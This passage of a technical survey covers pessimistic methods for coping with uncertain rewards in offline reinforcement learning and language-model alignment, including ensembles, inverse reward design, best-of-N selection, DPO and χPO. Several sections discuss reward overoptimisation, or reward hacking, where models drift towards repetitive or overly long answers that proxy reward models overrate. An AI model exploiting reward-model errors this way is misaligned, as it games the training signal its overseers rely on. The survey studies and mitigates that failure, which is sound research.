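| COMBO | The values of imagined states and actions | Value | No, the actor acts alone |
| Penalised TD-MPC | The planner's score, by disagreement about value | Value, as a stand-in for all the predictors | Yes |

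None of these methods accounts for uncertainty about the intended reward. Li and colleagues point out that MOPO and MOReL both assume the reward function is known. In a footnote to the MOPO paper, Yu and colleagues add that the theory also covers a learned reward if u bounds the error in predicting both the reward and the next state. But that bound would not cover errors in the logged rewards that the model learns to predict.

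### Accurate models and less conservatism

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these penalties work by correcting model errors. They replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones, which should make the penalties unnecessary if correcting errors is how they work. The penalties fell to zero, as intended, but the agents failed on most tasks.

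The cause was the length of the imagined rollouts. These methods usually stop a rollout after a few steps, before errors build up, so some states can appear only at the very end of one. The critic uses its estimates for those states as targets but never trains them, so values inflate just as they do for actions missing from a log. On one walking task, imagined rewards stayed below 10, but they would have had to reach about 100 million to explain the critic's values. Sims and colleagues conclude that the dynamics penalties had mostly been suppressing this problem by accident, and they propose lowering the values directly.

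Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, lengthen the rollouts instead. The critic's estimate at the end of an h-step rollout has weight γʰ in the target. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256, so an inflated estimate distorts the target much less. Their method, NEUBAY, routinely simulates between 64 and 512 steps and ends a rollout when the models disagree too much. It maximises average return over an ensemble of plausible models, without a penalty. Across 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, with the best results yet on seven.

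A small example in the paper shows how conservatism can reduce an agent's reward. One slot machine pays out half the time, and the log contains plays of that machine only. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never plays the second machine, whatever it pays. An agent trained on the average over plausible machines tries the second one briefly and then keeps to whichever pays better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if that machine is better.

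This agent can recover from a bad guess because it sees its rewards as it plays and a losing play does little harm. Often neither condition holds when the doubt is about the intended reward. A delivery robot that crosses the lawn still sees the programmed reward of 9 and gets no input about the gardener's reaction. So NEUBAY is a good argument against routine pessimism about dynamics, but it doesn't show that a robot can safely learn what its designers want by trial and error.

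### Doubt about what the designer wants

Inverse reward design, the method behind the lava robot in the first section, needs a way to decide which other rewards the engineer might have meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by following the written one),

where β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a distribution over true rewards, which leaves the weight on lava open.

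The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of those rewards, or by treating the robot's behaviour under the written reward as an expert demonstration and inferring a reward from it.

In one experiment, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training. At test time, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could go to the lava if the lava was closer than the real target. The cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target, because the evidence didn't show which sensor the engineer was relying on.

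In a harder version, the robot saw 50 raw numbers per square and had no label for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when the engineer's reward was a direct function of those numbers. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The planner took the worst sampled reward separately at each step, which worked better than taking one worst case for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had a limited number of samples. A worst case for the whole path needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step version needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind. Because the planner uses the sampled rewards at planning time, an engineer could switch from the worst case to the average without retraining anything.

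An agent can also plan for a mix of the worst case and the average. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) maximises a weighted sum of the average return over all reward hypotheses and the average return over the worst few per cent of them. If the delivery robot assigns a 10% chance to the lawn mattering, the lawn route averages 6.1 overall and −20 over the worst tenth. The robot then crosses the lawn only if the overall average gets more than about 96% of the weight. In a simulated factory with uncertain repair costs, the plan for the average never replaced worn parts, while the most cautious plan always replaced them in the oldest machines.

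### Auditing a policy with a reward posterior

Computing a distribution over rewards is slow if each candidate requires training a new policy, which Bayesian reward extrapolation avoids. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, start with 12 recorded games of varying quality and a label for each pair showing which is better. They train a network to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, then freeze it, so a reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. A set of weights is probable if it gives the better game in each pair the higher total. Generating 100,000 sets took about five minutes on a laptop, while the older method, which trains a policy for each set, took more than ten hours for one.

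Policies trained on the average of these rewards scored higher than the best recorded play in all five Atari games tested. In Breakout, they averaged 391 points, compared with 32 in the best recording. This training used no pessimism; Brown and colleagues used the lower end of the distribution only to evaluate finished policies.

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, they evaluated a policy that did nothing and so survived until the emulator timed out after nearly 100,000 steps:

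| Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |

Doing nothing looked better by the average estimate, but the pessimistic estimate showed that it was not. In Breakout, however, the pessimistic estimate ranked two policies in the wrong order. A policy that actually scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, while one that never released the ball had 1.0. None of the recorded players had reached the upper bricks, so the evidence didn't rule out that hitting them was bad, and choosing a different percentile could not have settled the question. Brown and colleagues settled it by adding one recording of each policy, with the first ranked above all the other recordings and the second below them. The 5th percentiles then became 289 and −13.5, respectively.

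This kind of audit also works on an end-to-end policy, since it needs only recordings of the policy's behavior. It evaluates the policy but doesn't give it anything to use when choosing actions.

### Where to put zero

Adding a constant to one reward hypothesis can change which option is best in the worst case, as it did for the delivery robot in the first section. Measuring every hypothesis relative to a common reference point removes arbitrary constants, but the choice of reference point can then determine which option is best.

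Suppose the robot must leave a parcel either on the porch or with a neighbour. If the customer cares about speed, the porch is worth 4 and the neighbour 1. If the customer fears theft, the porch is worth 0 and the neighbour 2.

| Zero point | Porch: speed, theft | Neighbour: speed, theft | Worst cases | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4, 0 | 1, 2 | 0 and 1 | Neighbour |
| Add 10 if the customer fears theft | 4, 10 | 1, 12 | 4 and 1 | Porch |
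| The neighbour counts as 0 | 3, −2 | 0, 0 | −2 and 0 | Neighbour |
| The porch counts as 0 | 0, 0 | −3, 2 | 0 and −3 | Porch |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the agent always chooses the option that counts as zero unless the alternative is better under every hypothesis. The reference point therefore determines what the agent does when it is in doubt, and the designers have to choose it with that in mind.

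Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three reference points for reward. If the starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is unsure. If the average behaviour from training counts as zero, it tries to do what it did in training. The third option compares each path with all the other paths available under the same reward. They think the training average performed best because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

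Brown, Niekum and Petrik use a human demonstrator as the reference and subtract the demonstrator's return from the agent's under each reward hypothesis. In their example, the demonstrator crosses only white squares, and the penalties for red and white squares are unknown. Without the subtraction, the cautious plan takes a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a high penalty too. Subtracting the demonstrator's return makes the cautious plan avoid red entirely, because the demonstrator also crossed white squares and much of their penalty cancels. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) applies the same idea when training a policy network, so places the demonstrator never visited count as riskier.

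When some runs last longer than others, adding a constant to the reward can also change which policy is best, even under a single hypothesis. An extra reward of 0.001 per step adds about 3 to the return of the best Beam Rider player in the table and about 100 to that of the policy that does nothing.

The zero point matters for dynamics penalties too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's permanent stopping state but gives it a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. This discourages unfamiliar actions if ordinary steps earn positive rewards. If every step has a reward of -1, stopping at 0 is better than continuing, which would give a planner an incentive to choose unfamiliar actions.

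### Errors that every member shares

Many of these methods estimate uncertainty from an ensemble, but critics often object that networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members. Suppose five reward networks, trained on a log of lawn crossings, predict 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2. Their standard deviation is about 0.14. If the true reward is −20, λ would have to be about 205 to bring the penalised estimate down to that value, and so large a λ would rule out almost everything else.

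MOReL's threshold has the same weakness. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the practical version of MOReL marks an action as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a set amount. If every member made the same error, the action would count as known.

The objection is weaker where data are missing. In the slot-machine example, Ni and colleagues' reward networks disagreed roughly ten times as much about the machine absent from the log as about the one in it. But disagreement can reveal that data are missing without accurately measuring the error. In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the model's real errors on two tasks that required new behaviour, and found that it predicted them poorly. The penalty they tested used the standard deviations that individual networks report, rather than disagreement between networks, so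 the result counts more against MOPO's penalty than against ensembles in general. The twenty critics from the previous section are more direct evidence of a shared error, since even the lowest of their estimates was far too high.

An ensemble also gives no information about parts of the agent it doesn't cover. With the true dynamics, Sims and colleagues' agents had no model error for an ensemble to detect, but their critics still failed. In Bayesian reward extrapolation, every sampled reward uses the same 64 frozen numbers. If those numbers don't distinguish two kinds of screen, every sampled reward gives both the same score, no matter how many samples are drawn.

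Adding members to the ensemble can't expose a wrong label, because they all learn from it. Inverse reward design avoids this problem in part, because its uncertainty covers all the rewards that would have worked as well as the written one in training. If the robot never met a lawn in training, rewards that penalise lawns stay in that set. But if it crossed lawns throughout training because the written reward favoured doing so, the method would treat those crossings as evidence that the designers approved.

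## How well does pessimism over a learned reward model work for language models?

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, much as Brown and colleagues trained Atari players from ranked recordings. They use the comparisons to build a reward model, which scores answers, and they can lower a score that seems doubtful. This pessimism has worked better when developers use the scores to pick one of several finished answers than when they use them to train the language model itself.

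### Training from comparisons

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then collect pairs of answers, record which one people prefer, and fit a reward model r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

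A gap of 1 between the scores means that people prefer A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the reference policy.

The scores are only estimates. Early in this last stage, the answers usually improve as the scores rise. If training continues, the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives repetitive and overly long answers as examples. It adds that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still fail as a target for optimisation.

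Checking every stage of training with human judges would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, which labelled the comparisons used to train other reward models. When the researchers optimised against one of these proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. They saw the same pattern whether they trained the language model or only selected among its answers.

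Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model where every answer is relevant to the prompt, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and σ is the spread of true rewards among answers. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws is only so far above average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by less than 40%. The limit holds however the learner uses the comparisons, so pessimism can prevent losses but can't raise it.

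The proof treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models do generalise to other answers, but the formula's predicted shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Three ways to combine reward models

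An ordinary reward model gives a single score without indicating how uncertain it is. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one short answer about who created Superman varied widely. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

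Suppose three reward models give answer A the scores 8, 7 and 3, and answer B the scores 6, 5.5 and 5.5.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.67 | A |
| Minimum | 3 | 5.5 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 3.67 | 5.64 | B |

The variance rule picks B whenever λ is above about 0.07. The scores don't show whether the 3 reflects a real fault in A or an error in the third reward model. If it is an error, the two pessimistic rules pick the worse answer.

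These rules also have the zero-point problem from the delivery robot example. The training formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to both of the third model's scores would not change its predictions about people's preferences. A would then have scores of 8, 7 and 8, and B would have 6, 5.5 and 10.5. The mean would still pick A, but the minimum and the variance rule would now pick A too.

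Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five small reward models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In one condition they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They selected the highest-scoring answer from as many as 12,500 candidates. Selecting by the ensemble's minimum score or by the variance rule produced no overoptimisation in either condition, while selecting by the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

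Ensembles can't remove errors that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found this in experiments in *Helping or Herding?*, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved it for averaged rewards.

### One formula for an uncertain reward

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from a single formula. They start with a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a probability distribution p over possible rewards instead of one score. This distribution can come from an ensemble or from a single reward model that outputs a mean and a variance.

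They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q and pays a price for departing from p:

effective reward = min over Q of [ average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) ].

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, which shifts weight towards the low rewards. Substituting this distribution back gives

effective reward = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ],

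where the average is over the original p. A large β makes changes expensive, so the result approaches the mean. A small β makes them cheap, and the result approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For the two answers above, with each reward model's score given equal probability, the formula gives:

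| β | A | B | Choice | A by the variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.76 | 5.66 | A | 5.77 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 5.64 | B | 3.67 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 5.54 | B | −17.3 |

The last column shows that at β = 0.1, the variance rule gives A a value of −17.3, although no reward model scored A below 3. Hahami and colleagues warn that the rule becomes too pessimistic in this way when β is small.

By default, they set β equal to the coefficient that keeps the language model near its reference policy, so engineers have one less number to tune. They add that the two coefficients serve different purposes and don't have to be equal.

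The same paper also derives an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating the choice of answer as Bayesian inference. At β = 1, it gives A a value of 7.22, well above its mean of 6. So the reason to lower an uncertain reward is to protect against reward models that err in the answer's favour, not the uncertainty itself.

The case for the formula is theoretical, and using it requires a realistic distribution. A variance estimated from five reward models is typically off by about 71%. Preference labels also usually omit the judge's confidence, so the reward model is trained on the same label whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure that A is better. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on stated confidence instead.

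### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Because the system uses the reward model every time it responds, an engineer can change the uncertainty penalty from one prompt to the next, as with the planning agents in the previous section.

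Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the method's weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The more answers the system scores, the more likely the highest score is an overestimate. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the number of answers, N, grows. HedgeTune, their algorithm for finding that point, needs examples with known true rewards.

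The most direct pessimistic method picks the answer whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate such bounds while allowing some judges to be less reliable than others. The expected shortfall from the best choice halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. However, the calculation assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the bounds cover uncertainty about the weights but not qualities that the features miss.

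### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a method that needs no estimate of doubt for each answer. Instead, it limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the original language model. The method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

max(0, (score − t) / β),

where β sets the caution and the method chooses the threshold t so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through sampled answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

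Suppose four equally likely answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.5, the method selects the top answer 52.5% of the time and the second-best 32.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it always selects the top answer.

The limit matters most for rare answers. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and the language model produces a bad answer with a perfect score once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-N with 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including that answer, and will then return it unless another answer ties with it. InferenceTimePessimism aims for a distribution in which no answer is more than 11 times as likely as it was under the language model, so the bad answer would appear at most about once in 900 tries.

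The guarantee depends on the reward model's typical error on the language model's own answers, ε, and on the coverage number C, which is small if the language model often produces good answers. If a quarter of its answers are good and we compare against always giving a good one, C is 4. With the best choice of β, the expected shortfall from that ideal is at most a constant times ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

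Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee. As N grows, the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks one part of the shortfall. They are also more likely to include a badly overrated answer, which makes another part grow like ε√N. Even with the ideal N, cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 may cut the shortfall by only a factor of 100. InferenceTimePessimism uses β to control caution and N only to control computing effort. For a fixed β, its guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, but the ideal β depends on ε and C, which engineers rarely know.

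In one set of tests, Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Of the twelve pairings of tasks and reward models, GSM8K with the weakest reward model was the only one where the two methods' margins of error didn't overlap, even though the researchers had picked the best β for their own method, InferenceTimePessimism. They suspect that tasks marked simply right or wrong suit best-of-N unusually well.

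### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it discourages all rare answers equally, including those the reward model scores correctly. Their alternative, caution, estimates uncertainty separately for each answer. It reverses a technique for encouraging exploration, which gives an agent extra reward for reaching states that a small network predicts badly.

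The researchers freeze the first ten layers of a reward model, which turn an answer into a list of internal features. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those features for answers that the language model itself wrote to GSM8K training questions. The predictor should do well on answers like these and badly on unusual ones. To choose an answer, the system subtracts λ times the squared prediction error from each answer's reward model score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the predictor requires questions but no marked answers.

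Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small language model, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. Accuracy with 512 candidates per question was as follows:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
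|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of candidates grew. Adding the penalty raised accuracy above that peak. Combining the two scores also worked slightly better than using the penalty alone, which is expected if both carry useful information.

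On BIG-Bench Hard, however, adding the reward model to the penalty halved the accuracy. The penalty alone selects the answer whose features are easiest to predict, usually one that resembles the language model's ordinary answers to maths questions. It does not estimate whether the answer is good. The protection therefore came from favouring typical answers rather than from a better lower bound on reward. Li and colleagues' offline agents did well with wrong rewards because pessimism similarly kept them close to the logged behaviour.

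Favouring typical answers helps only if typical answers are good. If a language model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, the penalty will tend to favour the mistake over a rare correct answer. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N, but they rule out this problem by assuming that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones.

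Part of the benefit also came from formatting. The instructions specified a format for the final number, and the reward model often favoured long explanations that didn't follow it. In one case, it ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th out of 1,000, while the combined score ranked it first. Yu and colleagues say that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number but not all follow the format, so some of the improvement on GSM8K probably comes from better formatting rather than better arithmetic.

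The reward model's internal features were still useful where its scores were misleading. When the researchers trained the predictor to reproduce the features of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

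### What fine-tuning keeps

Engineers can also use a pessimistic reward to fine-tune the language model, which then answers without the reward model. When Coste and colleagues did this with the same ensembles, the minimum and the variance rule only reduced overoptimisation, whereas in selection they had eliminated it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, and performance suffered. Fine-tuning is probably more prone to overoptimisation because it can keep shifting the model towards whatever the reward models overrate, while selection can return only answers the original model already writes.

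Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently. They penalise raising an answer's probability more heavily when its score is uncertain. In a toy problem with three options, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of producing a worse policy than choosing at random, and their method reduced this to 0.15%. They also fine-tuned 80 policies with each method for every pairing of language model and reward model they tested, and the variance-aware policies differed less from one another in quality than the ordinary ones did.

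Their method amounts to dividing each score by its variance, so the choice of zero point matters again. A score of −2 stays at −2 if its variance is 1, but becomes −0.5 if its variance is 4. Greater uncertainty therefore makes an answer more likely when its score is below zero.

In tests with four language models and fifteen datasets, Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked answers were outliers relative to the pre-RLHF model's answers in the reward model's internal features. They penalise this distance during fine-tuning and prove that doing so is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space. They also use the share of outliers as a warning to stop training early. This approach protects the model only to the extent that its pre-RLHF answers were sound.

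A best-of-N system can calculate a new penalty for an unfamiliar prompt. A fine-tuned model, like an actor trained with CQL, retains the effect of the pessimism but not the reasons for it. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability, and training with a KL coefficient of 1 reaches its optimum. A policy trained on the mean score chooses A about 58% of the time, and one trained on the minimum chooses it about 8% of the time. But training on a single, fully confident reward model that scored A at 3 and B at 5.5 would also give 8%.

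## Can a policy be trained pessimistically with no separate reward model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model with the implicit reward described in the first section. Developers can be pessimistic about that reward too, by changing the training loss or by training several policies and combining them.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of RLHF. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise

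average reward r(x, y) over its answers y − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near it. Now define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a little algebra, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_r is the best policy.

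This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The standard formula for people's preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = β log( π(A)/π_ref(A) ) − β log( π(B)/π_ref(B) ).

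DPO adjusts the policy until this formula makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This is the same fit that produces an ordinary reward model, with the reward written in terms of the policy. No reinforcement learning is needed afterwards, because the policy is already the best one for the reward it defines. A comparison changes the policy more when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

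In the first section's example, training raised the delivery network's probability of "new" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered its probability of "known" from 0.8 to 0.4. If β is 1, the implicit rewards are 1.10 and −0.69, which implies that people prefer the new route about 86% of the time. If β is 0.1, the same probabilities imply only 54%. Computing a reward estimate from the policy therefore also requires the reference policy and β. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Because of that constant, the log-ratio can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt.

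### Two kinds of coverage guarantee

DPO itself isn't pessimistic. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which someone preferred a to b. DPO can fit it perfectly by giving b zero probability. The loss then doesn't depend on how the policy divides the rest between a and c, so a policy that gives the worthless answer c half the time fits as well as one that always gives a.

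Theorists describe this weakness in terms of coverage. The coverage number of a policy is

C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers,

assuming that the answers in the data came from the reference policy. It is 1 for the reference policy itself. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives half the time has a coverage number of 2, and if the reference gives that answer only 1% of the time, the number is 100.

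A single-policy guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of any chosen rival, and the limit depends only on that rival's coverage number. If the rival has a coverage number of 2, poor data on other answers doesn't matter. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest coverage number of any policy the learner could produce. In the example, the learner might then need 50 times as much data to match the same rival, because it could be misled about the rare answer. Huang and colleagues explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO generally has only an all-policy guarantee, while pessimistic methods can achieve a single-policy one. The reference policy, where training starts, has a coverage number of 1, so a single-policy guarantee also prevents training from making the model much worse.

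### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Many developers rely on DPO's KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak. In the previous section's example, the language model writes a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward estimate overrates it. If that answer's estimated reward is 1, every other answer's is 0, and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and so gives it 69% of the time. This policy's KL divergence is only 5.7, but its coverage number is about 4,700.

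If the reward estimate's typical error on the reference policy's answers is ε, the coverage number C limits its average error on another policy's answers to about ε√C. Subtracting a penalty of βC keeps the remaining error bounded, since ε√C − βC is at most ε²/(4β) for any C. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a KL penalty can't guarantee the same bound.

Up to a constant, the coverage number is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL one. This changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. In the example above, the bad answer becomes about 9 times as likely instead of 6,900 times, so the policy gives it less than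 once in 1,000 tries.

A larger β would also protect DPO, but it would keep the policy too close to the reference. Huang and colleagues show this with an example that has four possible answers. In one version, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time. The safe answer is worth 0.5. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other nothing, but the learner doesn't know which. A hundred comparisons have about a 13% chance of including neither rare answer, in which case the learner may guess wrong. If it does, DPO with β at 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer about 60% of the time and earns 0.20 on average, less than the reference policy's 0.255. χPO gives the safe answer about 93% of the time and earns 0.47. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β lets DPO match χPO as the data grow.

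In this example, DPO also makes every answer in the data less likely, including the preferred ones. Several research groups have seen this when training real language models.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a model with a billion parameters, Pythia-1B, to write summaries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged how often its summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
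|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β better than DPO does, although it also got worse after four passes at the higher β. This was a preliminary test on one task with a small model.

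The theory also assumes that some reward function explains people's preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### A dispute over adding a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues propose a different change to DPO. They begin with a version of the worst-case rule in which an adversary chooses the reward function and pays a price for fitting the comparisons badly:

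max over π of min over r of [ η × (average r under π − average r over baseline answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + misfit of r to the comparisons ].

The baseline answers are a common reference point, and η controls how pessimistic the rule is. Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for this rule. The guarantee holds for general families of reward functions, including neural networks.

Solving the problem directly would be difficult, so they reverse the order and let the adversary choose r first. The best reply is then π_r, and the formulas above turn the expression in round brackets into

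−β × average of log( π_r / π_ref ) over the baseline answers.

The adversary makes this small by choosing a reward whose best policy gives the baseline answers a high probability. When we write everything in terms of the policy, the misfit becomes the DPO loss, and the rest becomes an ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate good answers. The resulting method, Regularized Preference Optimization, adds the two losses. The baseline answers can be the ones people preferred. In the example with answers a, b and c, the extra loss pushes the probability of a up to 1, which leaves no probability for c.

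Other developers had already added such a loss because it seemed to help, and Liu and colleagues offered an explanation. In their own tests on two chat models, DPO with the added loss did better than DPO alone.

Liu and colleagues say that the reversed order gives the same answer under "mild regularity conditions". Huang and colleagues reply that one of these conditions, convexity, is unrealistic for language models. A family of reward functions is convex if the average of any two members is also a member.

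Grand-Clément's example from the first section shows why this matters. There are two actions, and each earns 1 under a different candidate reward and 0 under the other. A policy that commits first can guarantee only one half, but it can always earn 1 if the adversary commits first. The order stops mattering if the adversary may also choose the average of the two rewards, under which both actions earn one half. But a single neural network generally can't produce the average of the outputs of two networks its size.

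Huang and colleagues turn this into a counterexample by adding a second prompt to their four-answer problem. When the data include neither rare answer, both candidate rewards fit equally well. The supervised loss doesn't separate them either, because the reference policy's answers are as likely under one reward's policy as under the other's. Training may therefore return the policy for the wrong reward, whatever weight the supervised loss has. The original rule would have found a policy that does reasonably well under both rewards.

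So the guarantee holds for the original rule but not for the loss developers actually use. The counterexample has only two candidate rewards and assumes that ties go the wrong way, so it doesn't show that the supervised loss fails in practice. But it does mean any benefit for language models has to be established by experiment.

### PEPO

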